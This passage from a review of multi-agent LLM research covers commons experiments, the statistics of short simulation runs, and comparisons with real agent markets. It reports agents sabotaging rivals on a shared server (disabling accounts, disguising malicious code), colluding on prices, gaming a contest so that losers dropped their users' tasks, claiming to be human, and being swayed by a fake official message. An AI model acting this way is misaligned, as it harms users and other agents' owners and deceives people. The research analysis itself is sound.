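| Strain | Nobody | 5.0% | 20.0% | 21 |
| Strain | Majority | 5.0% | 22.5% | 25 |
| Fatal scarcity | Nobody | 0% | 20.0% | 18 |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority | 2.5% | 25.0% | 18 |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 33 |
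| Fatal scarcity | Dictator | 15.0% | 27.5% | 19 |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority, with a full treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 56 |

Self-government probably helped when resources were plentiful, though the evidence is weaker than the rise in the success rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent suggests. When Rehm compared matched runs, twelve groups succeeded only with laws and three only without them. A difference that large would be unusual by chance (p = .035), but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211, well above the usual .05 threshold.

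Results also differed widely between models. Claude Haiku's groups succeeded in four of five runs with laws and in none without them, which accounts for almost half of the overall gain. Mistral Small's groups did worse with laws. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents didn't need laws, since they caught exactly 7 fish each and survived every time. Mistral Large's groups almost never overfished, but members starved in every run, with or without laws, apparently because they caught too little from a healthy lake.

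On the two poorer lakes, laws made almost no difference. Under fatal scarcity, 18 of the 200 agents were left at the end whether or not they could make laws.

### Why the groups voted down expulsion

The agents proposed expelling members but rarely passed laws that would do so. Across the three lakes, they proposed 2,171 valid laws and passed 531. They passed 35.4 per cent of catch limits and 23.4 per cent of welfare laws. Laws that marked at least one agent for removal in their sandbox test were the third most common type of proposal, but only 6 of 366 passed (1.6 per cent).

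Self-interest explains part of this. Under fatal scarcity, when a bill would remove them, agents voted for it only 6 per cent of the time. Agents who wrote such bills almost never put a name in the code. They wrote a general rule, such as removing whoever had joined most recently, and learned from the sandbox whom it would remove. Without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own bill 66 per cent of the time when it would remove only others, and 19 per cent when it would remove them.

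But the agents whom a bill would spare voted for it only 18 per cent of the time, and self-interest can't explain that. They may have objected to how many agents the bills would remove. Of the 118 bills under fatal scarcity that named victims, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once. A depleted lake may require removing that many, but removing one is enough when the lake is full, and Rehm doesn't report how many bills would have removed more agents than the stock required.

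Only one of those 91 bills passed. A Claude Sonnet agent wrote it in a group whose stock had fallen critically low, and it removed four of the five members, including the author. Three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been active. Of the 40 ordinary self-governing groups, only this one lasted twelve rounds without starvation, so the 2.5 per cent in the table comes entirely from a group that had expelled four-fifths of its members.

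All seven groups that removed someone in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that first removed someone after the sixth round. This is consistent with delay making starvation more likely, but the samples are small, and groups healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway.

### Named victims and later removals

Expulsion laws passed more easily if they would remove an agent only after the stock fell below some level. The sandbox test of such a law showed nobody leaving, and the ballot listed no victim. Under fatal scarcity, including the runs with extended reasoning or a treasury, these laws passed 34.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for laws that named a victim.

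Laws of the two kinds may differ in other ways, so Rehm ran a controlled replay. It used a law that a Mistral Small agent had written in one of the games, which capped catches in an emergency and removed any agent unable to meet its needs. Rehm changed the threshold so that the law removed an agent either at once, with the victim's name on the ballot, or only if the stock later fell to 10. All eight models voted on the versions in otherwise identical situations. The law passed 8.3 per cent of the time when it named a victim and 54.7 per cent when it deferred the removal. Matched immediate and deferred versions that protected the same agent passed 60.1 and 63.0 per cent of the time, respectively, so a general preference for deferred laws does not explain the gap.

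Voters had mostly noticed what the deferred law would do, since two-thirds of their written reasons mentioned the removal. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full source code, 80 per cent of the reasons mentioned it, yet the deferred version still passed 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the named one.

A second replay separated the name from the timing:

| | Ballot names no victim | Ballot names the victim |
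|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later, if the stock falls | 55.0% | 33.0% |

The timing of a removal affected approval more than whether an agent was named. Naming an agent mainly lowered that agent's own approval. For deferred removals, naming the voter cut approval from 53.8 to 15.3 per cent, while naming another agent cut it only from 56.1 to 50.6 per cent.

Rehm concludes that what such a group enacts depends more on the form of the choice than on the agents' ethics. That is a reasonable explanation for the effect of naming a victim. The effect of timing also has a more ordinary explanation, because a removal that depends on a future crisis may never happen. In the games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 laws that passed with a victim named, but only 24 of the 66 that passed without one. An agent that accepts a deferred law therefore accepts a smaller risk, and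 many people would also treat a possible future removal differently from an immediate one.

The deferred version of the law passes most easily, but it may come too late to save many agents, because it takes effect only when the stock is nearly gone and the lake can feed just one or two.

### How willing agents were to leave

To find out what influences these votes, Rehm ran another experiment with a simpler law that immediately removed one named agent. The eight models cast 5,760 votes on it. Rehm varied the lake, whether the law removed the voter or another agent, whether the model used extended reasoning, and which short note, if any, came before the ballot.

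| Note before the ballot | Approved removing another agent | Approved own removal | Approved own removal, fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Own survival comes first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Without a note, agents accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when resources were plentiful and 34 per cent of the time when scarcity was fatal, so they responded to whether the sacrifice would help anyone. The notes had a much larger effect, changing acceptance from 2.5 per cent to 91 per cent on the same lake with the same law.

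This range shows how steerable the agents are but is poor evidence of a hidden readiness for self-sacrifice. Rehm describes the framing as a single sentence, but the duty note is a short paragraph that calls willingness to expel members a virtue and promises that sacrifice will bring communal survival. An agent that votes to leave after reading it is largely following the prompt. Rehm therefore treats the effect as an upper limit on what framing can do.

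The due-process note lowered approval of removing another agent by about 28 points, compared with 10 for the warning that the agent would not survive. The note permitted removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, and the proposed law met none of these conditions. Voters who rejected the law were following a stated rule, so the larger drop does not show that the models give more weight to procedure than to death. More surprisingly, agents still approved the removal in 22.5 per cent of votes, against that rule.

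Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots under every note, but they often still voted to remove someone. They reported concern about as often when they voted for removal as when they voted against it.

A group whose votes depend so heavily on wording is also open to manipulation. In a small exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a needless expulsion from a rich lake. A fake official correction raised approval from 3 votes out of 40 to 37. It falsely stated that the lake was failing and that the victim had agreed to leave and would receive support afterwards.

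### Reasoning, dictatorship and a treasury

Extended reasoning and a treasury each raised success under fatal scarcity to 27.5 per cent, or 11 runs out of 40, by opposite routes.

With extended reasoning, the agents passed 62 per cent of their proposals, compared with 24 per cent without it. All eleven successful groups reduced their membership. Six of them ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or Nano, the two models that had never proposed an expulsion without extended reasoning. Nano had made only nine proposals of any kind in its fifteen ordinary games, and none had passed. Extended reasoning seems to have helped these two models by getting them to use the legislature at all.

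With a treasury, the share of proposals calling for expulsion fell from 23 to 6 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. As a result, more agents remained with a treasury (56) than with extended reasoning (33), although both conditions had the same success rate.

The treasury still failed in 29 of 40 runs. All eleven successes came from three models: Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet and Mistral Large. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups never proposed a law, so they had no way to use the money, and they lost the lake after an average of 3.4 rounds. One Mistral Small group passed a law to top up poor agents' accounts, but the law's code never deducted the payments from the treasury. The law had passed its sandbox test because no account was low enough at the time to trigger a payment. Whenever an agent later needed help, the software cancelled the transfer because it would have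 created resources from nothing.

Agents can also overuse a reserve. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy store that refilled over time and told each to keep its own electricity running. The agents, which ran on GPT, Gemini or Grok models, could draw on the store freely but could not talk or make rules. They preserved it as long as the group's needs did not exceed its maximum refill rate. In the harshest condition, their early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and they ran the store down. The researchers calculated that even selfish planners would have preserved it if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. Rehm's treasury was safer from such depletion because it could be opened only by law.

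The dictator could enact any valid law without a vote, and the software would not let a law remove the dictator. All 32 expulsion laws took effect, but only six of the 40 runs succeeded, four on Qwen 3.5 122B and two on Claude Sonnet. Haiku and the two GPT models never proposed an expulsion as dictators, so removing the vote could not lead to one. Dictators also passed slightly fewer laws per run than majorities (3.27 compared with 3.73), while majorities with extended reasoning passed 10.62. Rehm therefore can't tell whether concentrating power was itself a poor remedy or whether these dictators passed too few laws. Testing a dictator with extended reasoning would help to settle this.

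Power over the resource looks much more dangerous than power over the law. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) studied four agents sharing a stock that doubled each round. In some games, one agent chose its catch after seeing the others' catches. This leader was either a "boss", with the same catch limit as everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left. Across the six models for which Borah gives full figures, the stock lasted twelve rounds in 90 per cent of runs among equals, 47 per cent with a boss, 23 per cent with a king, and 13 per cent with a king who could also lie about the size of the stock. The agents needed no upkeep and the stock could support them all, so adding a leader made most groups fail at a problem that equals usually solved.

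### Rules or resources?

The size of the lake mattered more than the right to make laws. Groups without laws on the rich lake succeeded in 52.5 per cent of runs, while groups with laws on the poorest lake succeeded in 2.5 per cent. This strongly supports the view that resources determine whether a group succeeds, at least where upkeep is strict and a single shortfall can kill.

The treasury result supports both views. Money made it possible to save everyone, but it reached the agents only through a law, and it didn't help groups that emptied the lake. Rehm didn't test a treasury that paid out automatically, so the experiment can't show how many more groups the same money would have saved without a vote.

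Rules can do much more when there is enough for everyone. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank that has fifteen depositors and stays solvent if enough of them leave their money in. Each withdrawal can force the bank to sell assets at a discount, which gives the other depositors a reason to withdraw too. The bank failed in 77 per cent of simulations when depositors had no way to make agreements, and in 26 per cent when they could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing.

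Participants also didn't need to be paid to commit. Across the bank and two similar settings, about 30 per cent committed early when the bank or borrower paid them to, compared with 57 to 60 per cent under the two unpaid arrangements. This may be partly because each promised payment added to the debts of an institution already short of cash. A bank run resembles Rehm's rich lake more than the poorest one because everyone can come out well if they hold back, though no agreement among depositors could give the bank more money than it had.

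It also matters who writes the rules. In the public goods game of *Internal vs. External*, agents scored 0.47 under a constitution that an automated search had developed beforehand and 0.38 under laws they wrote themselves, on a scale where the maximum was about 0.6. The constitution required everyone to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. When the researchers changed the game so that each contribution lost value, agents under the constitution kept obeying it and scored 0.48, while those who wrote their own laws scored 0.54. Agents who share a shrinking lake also need to adjust their rules, which is a reason to let them amend their laws even if an outsider would draft better ones.

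Better drafting has limits too. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that no common set of rules can remove all loss of welfare when contracts can't distinguish every relevant future situation. It proposes agents that give weight to one another's welfare as well as their own. Rehm's duty and self-interest notes show that one prompt can quickly produce something like this concern for others and another can quickly undo it.

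All of Rehm's games used one kind of commons and groups of five, with five runs per model in each condition. Most of the eight models were the cheaper versions in their families. Each voting experiment tested only one law, so a differently worded expulsion might pass more or less often. The general pattern in the games is more certain, because nearly every group failed on the poorest lake, whichever model it used, and the arithmetic explains why. It is much less certain how often stronger models would agree in time on who should leave, because extended reasoning alone changed the result so much.

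## What short runs can show about the long run

The simulated towns ran for anywhere from two game days to fifteen real days. Akkil and colleagues expect deployed agents to run for weeks to months, and they object to short tests. The same objection applies to their own fifteen-day runs if the question is whether a population would last a year.

### What fifteen days without a collapse rule out

Suppose a population has the same chance p of collapsing on each day, whatever has happened before. It then survives n days with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a run of fifteen days without a collapse excludes the values of p for which

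(1 − p)^15 < 0.05, or p > 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The survival of Claude's town in Emergence World therefore rules out only daily chances of collapse above about 18 per cent. This limit is very weak, because a population with an 18 per cent daily chance of collapse would last less than a week on average. Five such runs without a collapse would rule out daily chances above about 4 per cent. Dividing 3 by the total number of days without a collapse gives nearly the same limits.

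| Fifteen-day runs, none collapsing | Excludes daily chances above | Chance of lasting 15 days is at least | Chance of lasting a year is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 55% | practically 0 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 86% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 97% | 48% |
| 692 | 0.03% | 99.6% | 90% |

A population with a 1 per cent daily chance of collapse would survive a fifteen-day test 86 per cent of the time but have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year.

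A single run of each town is also weak evidence that the two differ. If Claude's and Grok's towns both had about a 6 per cent chance of collapsing each day, Claude's would still last fifteen days while Grok's collapsed within four in about 9 per cent of pairs of runs. The chance of getting that result in three pairs in a row would be less than one in a thousand. The case that the model caused the difference therefore depends heavily on the repeated runs that Akkil and colleagues mention but haven't published.

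### Why the risk may not stay constant

The assumption of a constant chance of collapse fails badly in the shared fishery. Fishers who take one ton too many each month will always empty the lake in the sixth month and never sooner, so a five-month test would show no collapse. Savings can also delay a collapse. By the earlier estimate, an agent in Emergence World can live for about five days on its starting energy and credits, so a three-day run might not reveal that a town never awards grants.

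Risk can also rise as memories and laws accumulate. Claude's agents expanded their constitution from five articles to 37, and any new law may contain a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances. The welfare law in Rehm's fishery, for example, failed when an agent finally needed a payment. Longer prompts may cause mistakes too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models a task and then a version with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the steps that both versions shared, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. These were short artificial tasks, but an agent whose prompt fills up with old quarrels might also get worse at recharging. However, agents might build up savings and settle into good routines, which would lower the risk.

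Even data from many runs can mislead about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, measured by how long a person would need. According to Zhao, Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant or rising.

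The collapse rate can fall even if no town becomes safer. Suppose half of all towns have a 20 per cent daily chance of collapse and half have a 1 per cent chance. On the first day, 10.5 per cent of them collapse. By the sixteenth day, nearly all the fragile towns have collapsed, and only about 1.7 per cent of the remaining towns collapse that day. The rate has fallen sixfold because the fragile towns have dropped out. Repeated runs of the same case can help distinguish this effect from towns becoming safer, which is another reason to run each combination of model and rules several times.

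Researchers can drop the assumption of a constant chance altogether. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studies how many steps agents take before they end an episode by making a claim, using the model

log(h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + X_i · β

Here h_i(t) is the chance that agent i stops at step t if it has lasted until then, and X_i describes the experimental conditions. The term α_t lets the risk vary from step to step. The analysis counts agents that reach the twenty-step limit as having lasted at least that long, not as lasting forever. The same method would work for collapsing towns, but it can't estimate the risk on day 16 from runs that all stop on day 15.

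### How much identical runs differ

The three baseline towns in the first CoordX World study ran under identical rules, yet they ended with two to seven survivors and 0 to 33 crimes. Two of the three collapsed, which is compatible with a true chance of collapse from 9 to 99 per cent.

Other conditions varied just as much. In the three towns where software blocked every crime, it refused 75, 9 and 3 attempts. In a later study, the software refused 93 attempts in one town and between 4 and 14 in each of four others under the same rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave each run a seed, a number that fixes the random choices of the world engine, but the language model's replies still varied, so rerunning a town with the same seed doesn't reproduce the original run.

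Akkil and colleagues report much more consistency, with repeated runs producing the same kinds of results but different numbers. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say instead that Emergence AI ran one world per model, perhaps because the company released logs from only one run for each town.

Both accounts of variation could be right. Survival in CoordX World averaged four to six agents in most settings, close to the threshold for collapse, so one or two deaths could change a run's label. Emergence World's uniform towns ended with all ten agents or none, so their details could vary much more without changing the label. "In kind" is also a loose standard when the researchers choose the categories. Publishing the number of survivors, the date of each death and the crime count for every run would show how consistent the towns were.

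Chance can also lead similar groups of people to different outcomes. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes an experiment by Gallo in which groups of six buyers bargained with a computer-run seller over 17 tokens. Under one arrangement, 11 of 13 groups settled on a shared demand, which ranged from 9 to 14 tokens across groups. Each of those 11 groups had a stable norm, but observing one would not have revealed what another would settle on.

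### Conventions that last and then tip

A branch of game theory studies what happens to such norms over very long periods. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, distinguished between an attractor, which a system settles into if left alone, and a state that lasts when random disturbances continue. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) applied this idea to people who usually choose the best reply to what they have seen others do but occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically follows one convention almost all the time in the long run. This convention, called stochastically stable, is the one that is hardest to leave, and it may not be the best for the group.

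Suppose ten agents meet in random pairs and choose between working alone and working together. Working alone earns 2 points whatever the partner does. Choosing to work together earns 3 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise. If a share x of the group chooses to work together, an agent that joins them earns 3x on average, so joining is the better choice when x is above two-thirds. Each agent reconsiders about once a day and makes the better choice 95 per cent of the time.

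Both conventions sustain themselves, but they aren't equally hard to leave. If everyone works together, the group tips once four agents have lapsed, because only six are left and six is less than two-thirds of ten. If everyone works alone, seven must lapse. They also have to lapse at around the same time, since an agent that has made a mistake usually corrects it when it next reconsiders. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a later survey with the same title as Foster and Young's paper, uses the same payoffs and gives a formula for the share of time a group spends in each state. For ten agents, it gives these results:

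| Convention | Lapses needed to tip it | Average time before it tips | Share of time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working together | 4 | about 310 days | 0.015% |
| Working alone | 7 | more than 5,000 years | 99.985% |

A group that starts by working together is still working together after fifteen days in about 95 per cent of runs. A fifteen-day experiment would therefore nearly always show a convention that the group rarely follows in the long run, and repeating the experiment from the same start would make the mistaken conclusion look more certain. Even if the five towns of Emergence World had reached attractors, they might not have stayed in them.

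The long run can also be too distant to matter. If the agents made the worse choice 1 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, cooperation would last about 360 years on average. An operator planning to run the group for one year would then care much more about how the group starts than about which convention is stochastically stable.

The prediction also depends on which mistakes agents are more likely to make. Sandholm gives an example with 100 agents in which the reward for working together rises more steeply as others join. The group spends nearly all its time working alone if all mistakes are equally likely, but nearly all its time working together if mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Applying the theory to language models would require measuring how often they depart from a convention and whether they do so less when they would lose more by it.

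Agents that share a model may also make the same mistake together. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which agents built on one model made correlated choices, so when one made a poor decision, many others tended to make it too. Four lapses among ten agents are very unlikely if each agent errs independently, but much less unlikely if one misleading message can confuse all ten. The theory also usually assumes a group large enough that no single member matters much, and a town of ten agents is very small. Young notes that a prominent individual can steer a small group towards a new norm.

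Extinction needs separate treatment because, unlike a breakdown in cooperation, it can't be reversed without outside help. If a town's daily chance of extinction never falls below some fixed level above zero, the town will eventually die out. The useful question is then how long it is likely to last, and we can't answer that by comparing conventions.

### Whether societies tip suddenly

The ten-agent example shows how a society could reach the kind of sudden tipping point that Akkil and colleagues warn about. The group cooperates for months with an occasional lapse. The final drop from ten cooperators to six typically takes only two or three days, so a supervisor who checked once a week could easily miss it.

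A fast collapse doesn't prove there was a tipping point. An overfished lake also empties suddenly at the end, but anyone who knows how fish reproduce could have predicted it from the first harvest. Grok's agents may have been running down their credits just as predictably. Evidence of a tipping point would be a group that recovers from a small disturbance but not from a slightly larger one, and the original five towns don't offer that comparison.

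In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of 25 GPT-4o agents, each of which had to earn about one unit of resources a day in shared factories or die. They used prompts to change the values of some or all of the agents and ran several trials per setting. The average population over the run changed abruptly when they suppressed benevolence in around 25 per cent of the agents, or when they promoted the pursuit of power in around 75 per cent.

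These results show that a community's fate needn't change in proportion to its membership. But Zhang and colleagues tested only five shares, 25 percentage points apart, so a steep but smooth change could look like a jump. They also compared different communities, which doesn't show that one community would flip over time. Their other analysis is more useful for that question. They estimated how the population tended to change from each size it reached and found two equilibria, sizes at which the expected change is zero. Such estimates can indicate whether a community that loses some members will recover or keep shrinking.

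Experiments with people have tested tipping more directly. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes one in which the researchers set the tipping threshold at 43 per cent and used a model to predict that groups would not tip, even though their members would prefer the new norm. Pressure to conform easily trapped the groups. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showing that measurable features of a population can predict where it will tip. In their work on committed minorities, Ashery and colleagues measured tipping thresholds for language models, but only for a choice between letters.

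Deliberate shocks could test whether a town has a tipping point. Because a simulation can be saved and copied, a researcher could make fifty copies of a healthy town and take no credits from the agents in ten of them, one credit from each agent in the next ten, and so on up to four. If there is a tipping point, nearly all the towns should recover from losses below some threshold and nearly all should die from larger ones. If the survival rate instead falls steadily with each additional credit taken, the decline is gradual. Emergence World can already stage sudden scarcity, infrastructure failures and attacks by a rogue agent.

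### Whether the first week predicts the outcome

Akkil and colleagues claim that the first week essentially fixed each town's outcome, which is hard to reconcile with a constant daily risk of collapse. If the chance of collapse were the same every day whatever the agents had done, the day before a collapse would look like any other day, and no warning system could work. Early warning requires a risk that builds up visibly, as it does in an overfished lake.

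The five towns can't show whether the first week adds any information, because each ran on a different model or mixture of models. Anyone who knew from earlier runs how Grok's towns usually ended could have made the same forecast before the first day. Akkil and colleagues say that small differences on the first day grew into large ones by the second week. The outcome could still have been fixed by day seven, but this suggests that the differences that decide it might at first be too small to recognise.

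A fair test would use many towns with the same model and rules but different outcomes. Forecasters would develop a method on some runs, then use it unchanged to predict the rest from their early logs alone. The published CoordX runs would allow a small trial. In the first study, 8 of 21 towns collapsed within three game days, so a forecaster who always predicted survival would be right about 13 of the 21, or 62 per cent. A method based on the first day's logs would have to be right about 18 to do clearly better. It should also predict collapses among towns that are still healthy, since it is easy to predict the collapse of a town with four agents left.

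The most direct test of the claim about the first week would be to save a town at the end of day seven and run ten continuations from that point, with the same memories, laws and balances. If half survived and half died, the outcome was not yet settled by day seven. If all ten ended the same way, the chance of a different ending would be at most about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Repeating this from days one, three and five would show when the outcome became hard to change, and therefore how much time a supervisor would have to intervene.

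## Whether simulated societies predict deployed agents

Continuing a saved town ten times would show a great deal about that town, but not whether agents behave the same way when they spend real money for real people, as some had begun to do by late 2026. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to $20-a-month subscribers (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many people let an agent spend money.

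In some workplaces, agents already work more hours than people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked.

### An artificial town with real agents

Emergence AI's researchers argue that simulated worlds like theirs are the right place to look for problems with agents. According to Live Science, the company compares ordinary tests, which are short and use well-defined tasks, to exams. Ravi Kokku, its co-founder, asked in Shaastra how a business would know, six months from now, whether its agents were drifting from their goals. His colleague Prasenjit Dey expects companies to mix agents from several builders, some of whom test less thoroughly than others, and worries that one agent might spot a weakness in another and collude with it.

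Simulated societies have an advantage over most simulations because they run the same language models that businesses would deploy, whereas a traffic simulation uses equations in place of drivers. James He, whose company Artificial Societies uses language models to predict how people react to news and policies, told Shaastra that the models learned from the internet, where people interact very differently than they do in person. This is a serious problem for predicting people, but it matters less for predicting agents, which may behave in the same ways when deployed as people do online.

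Sceptics reply that the agents are playing a game. In Emergence World, "arson" is a function call that burns no real home. A language model has learned from many stories in which characters burn things down, so it may be continuing a story rather than revealing how it would treat someone's actual property. Hyland-Wood and colleagues took this view of the crimes in CoordX World. The builders' choices also determine much of the result. For example, adding paid work to CoordX World let some agents survive without any change of model.

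The point about the builders is hard to dispute, and it means a simulation can show something agents might do, but not how often they would do it elsewhere. The point about games is easier to test, because it suggests that agents should stop playing a part once the consequences are real.

### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real but small consequences. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's answers became the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. For a week, software picked agents at random in a chat channel, and the agent picked could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in or approve a purchase. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange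 the goods.

The agents still played roles. One employee had asked for the style of a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent haggled over a folding bike in that voice. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet. The people and the dog still went on the outing. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model that ran a real office shop claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. An agent can evidently play a role while handling real goods, so the game objection is less reassuring than it sounds. These roles were harmless, though, and don't show that an agent would carry a violent role into real business.

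The company also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

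People barely noticed the difference and rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference to owners' gains. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding in CoordX World that one combative profile accounted for most of the crime, because the CoordX researchers counted agents' actions and Anthropic measured owners' gains. The cowboy's agent also followed its instructions faithfully, so an instruction can change an agent's conduct without improving its results.

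Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed with a more controlled market, in which employees at six offices each gave away a book. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the results don't rest on a single run. The model again mattered more to the bargaining than the instructions did. The agents traded well but knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

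Both projects support the finding from the simulated towns that the underlying model affects outcomes, but only for bargaining, where the difference was a few dollars. Neither project measured survival, and all the agents were versions of Claude working for colleagues with little reason to cheat one another.

### The same model in a town and on a server

Anthropic found much worse behaviour when it gave agents incompatible orders. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real deployment inspired the test.

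The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. These commands would do the same damage on a company's server, so they are much harder to dismiss as moves in a game. One agent wrote that locking the others out was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", which suggests it took the possibility of real victims seriously. The agents may still have suspected a test, and their written reasoning is only weak evidence of their motives.

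Each model went through 120 four-hour episodes. The agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of the episodes with Mythos 5. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled.

Sonnet 4.6 also ran the crime-free Claude town in Emergence World, but inferring a peaceful disposition from that record would have led to badly wrong predictions about the server. The two results are compatible because only one language could win on the server, while the town's residents could all succeed at once and never had to fight over a job that only one of them could finish. A simulated town can predict conduct only in situations that resemble those its residents faced.

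The truces may not please the agents' users either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. A deployed agent that avoids conflict with other agents can therefore fail to do what its user asked.

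### Prices, crowds and first offers

Anthropic's researchers also tested pricing in a market where several sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Each seller can gain by undercutting the others, which should push the price down towards cost. The researchers gave between three and eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without direct communication matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

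Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar collusion with different models and a different kind of market, so the result doesn't depend on one set of rules. But both markets were simulated, and real sellers also face rivals outside the group, customers who can buy something else, and competition authorities. The experiments show that agents can reach high prices, but not that they have kept prices high in a real market.

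Agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, which could matter more for collapse. In one Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. When agents had to share a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The commons failed because its users all made the same choice, much like the fishers who emptied GovSim's lake in the first month. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models.

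Some market problems need neither malice nor collusion. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain meal and outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V · F − P

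Here V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price, so a customer who pays $18 for a suitable meal that costs $20 on average gains $22. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $18.

With a perfect search that showed only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. All the models also favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

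Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from extra choice comes partly from their own design, which is the sceptics' point about builders. Still, if deployed shopping agents also favour speed over quality, good businesses could lose customers to ones that are only faster. The market would survive but serve people badly, and researchers who only counted surviving agents would miss the failure.

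### More than a year in the open

The AI Village has run far longer than any of the simulated towns. The non-profit AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four agents that worked two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich wrote *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents run on models from several companies, and each has its own virtual computer. They share a group chat, use email and the web, and spend one to three weeks at a time on a common goal, such as raising money for a charity.

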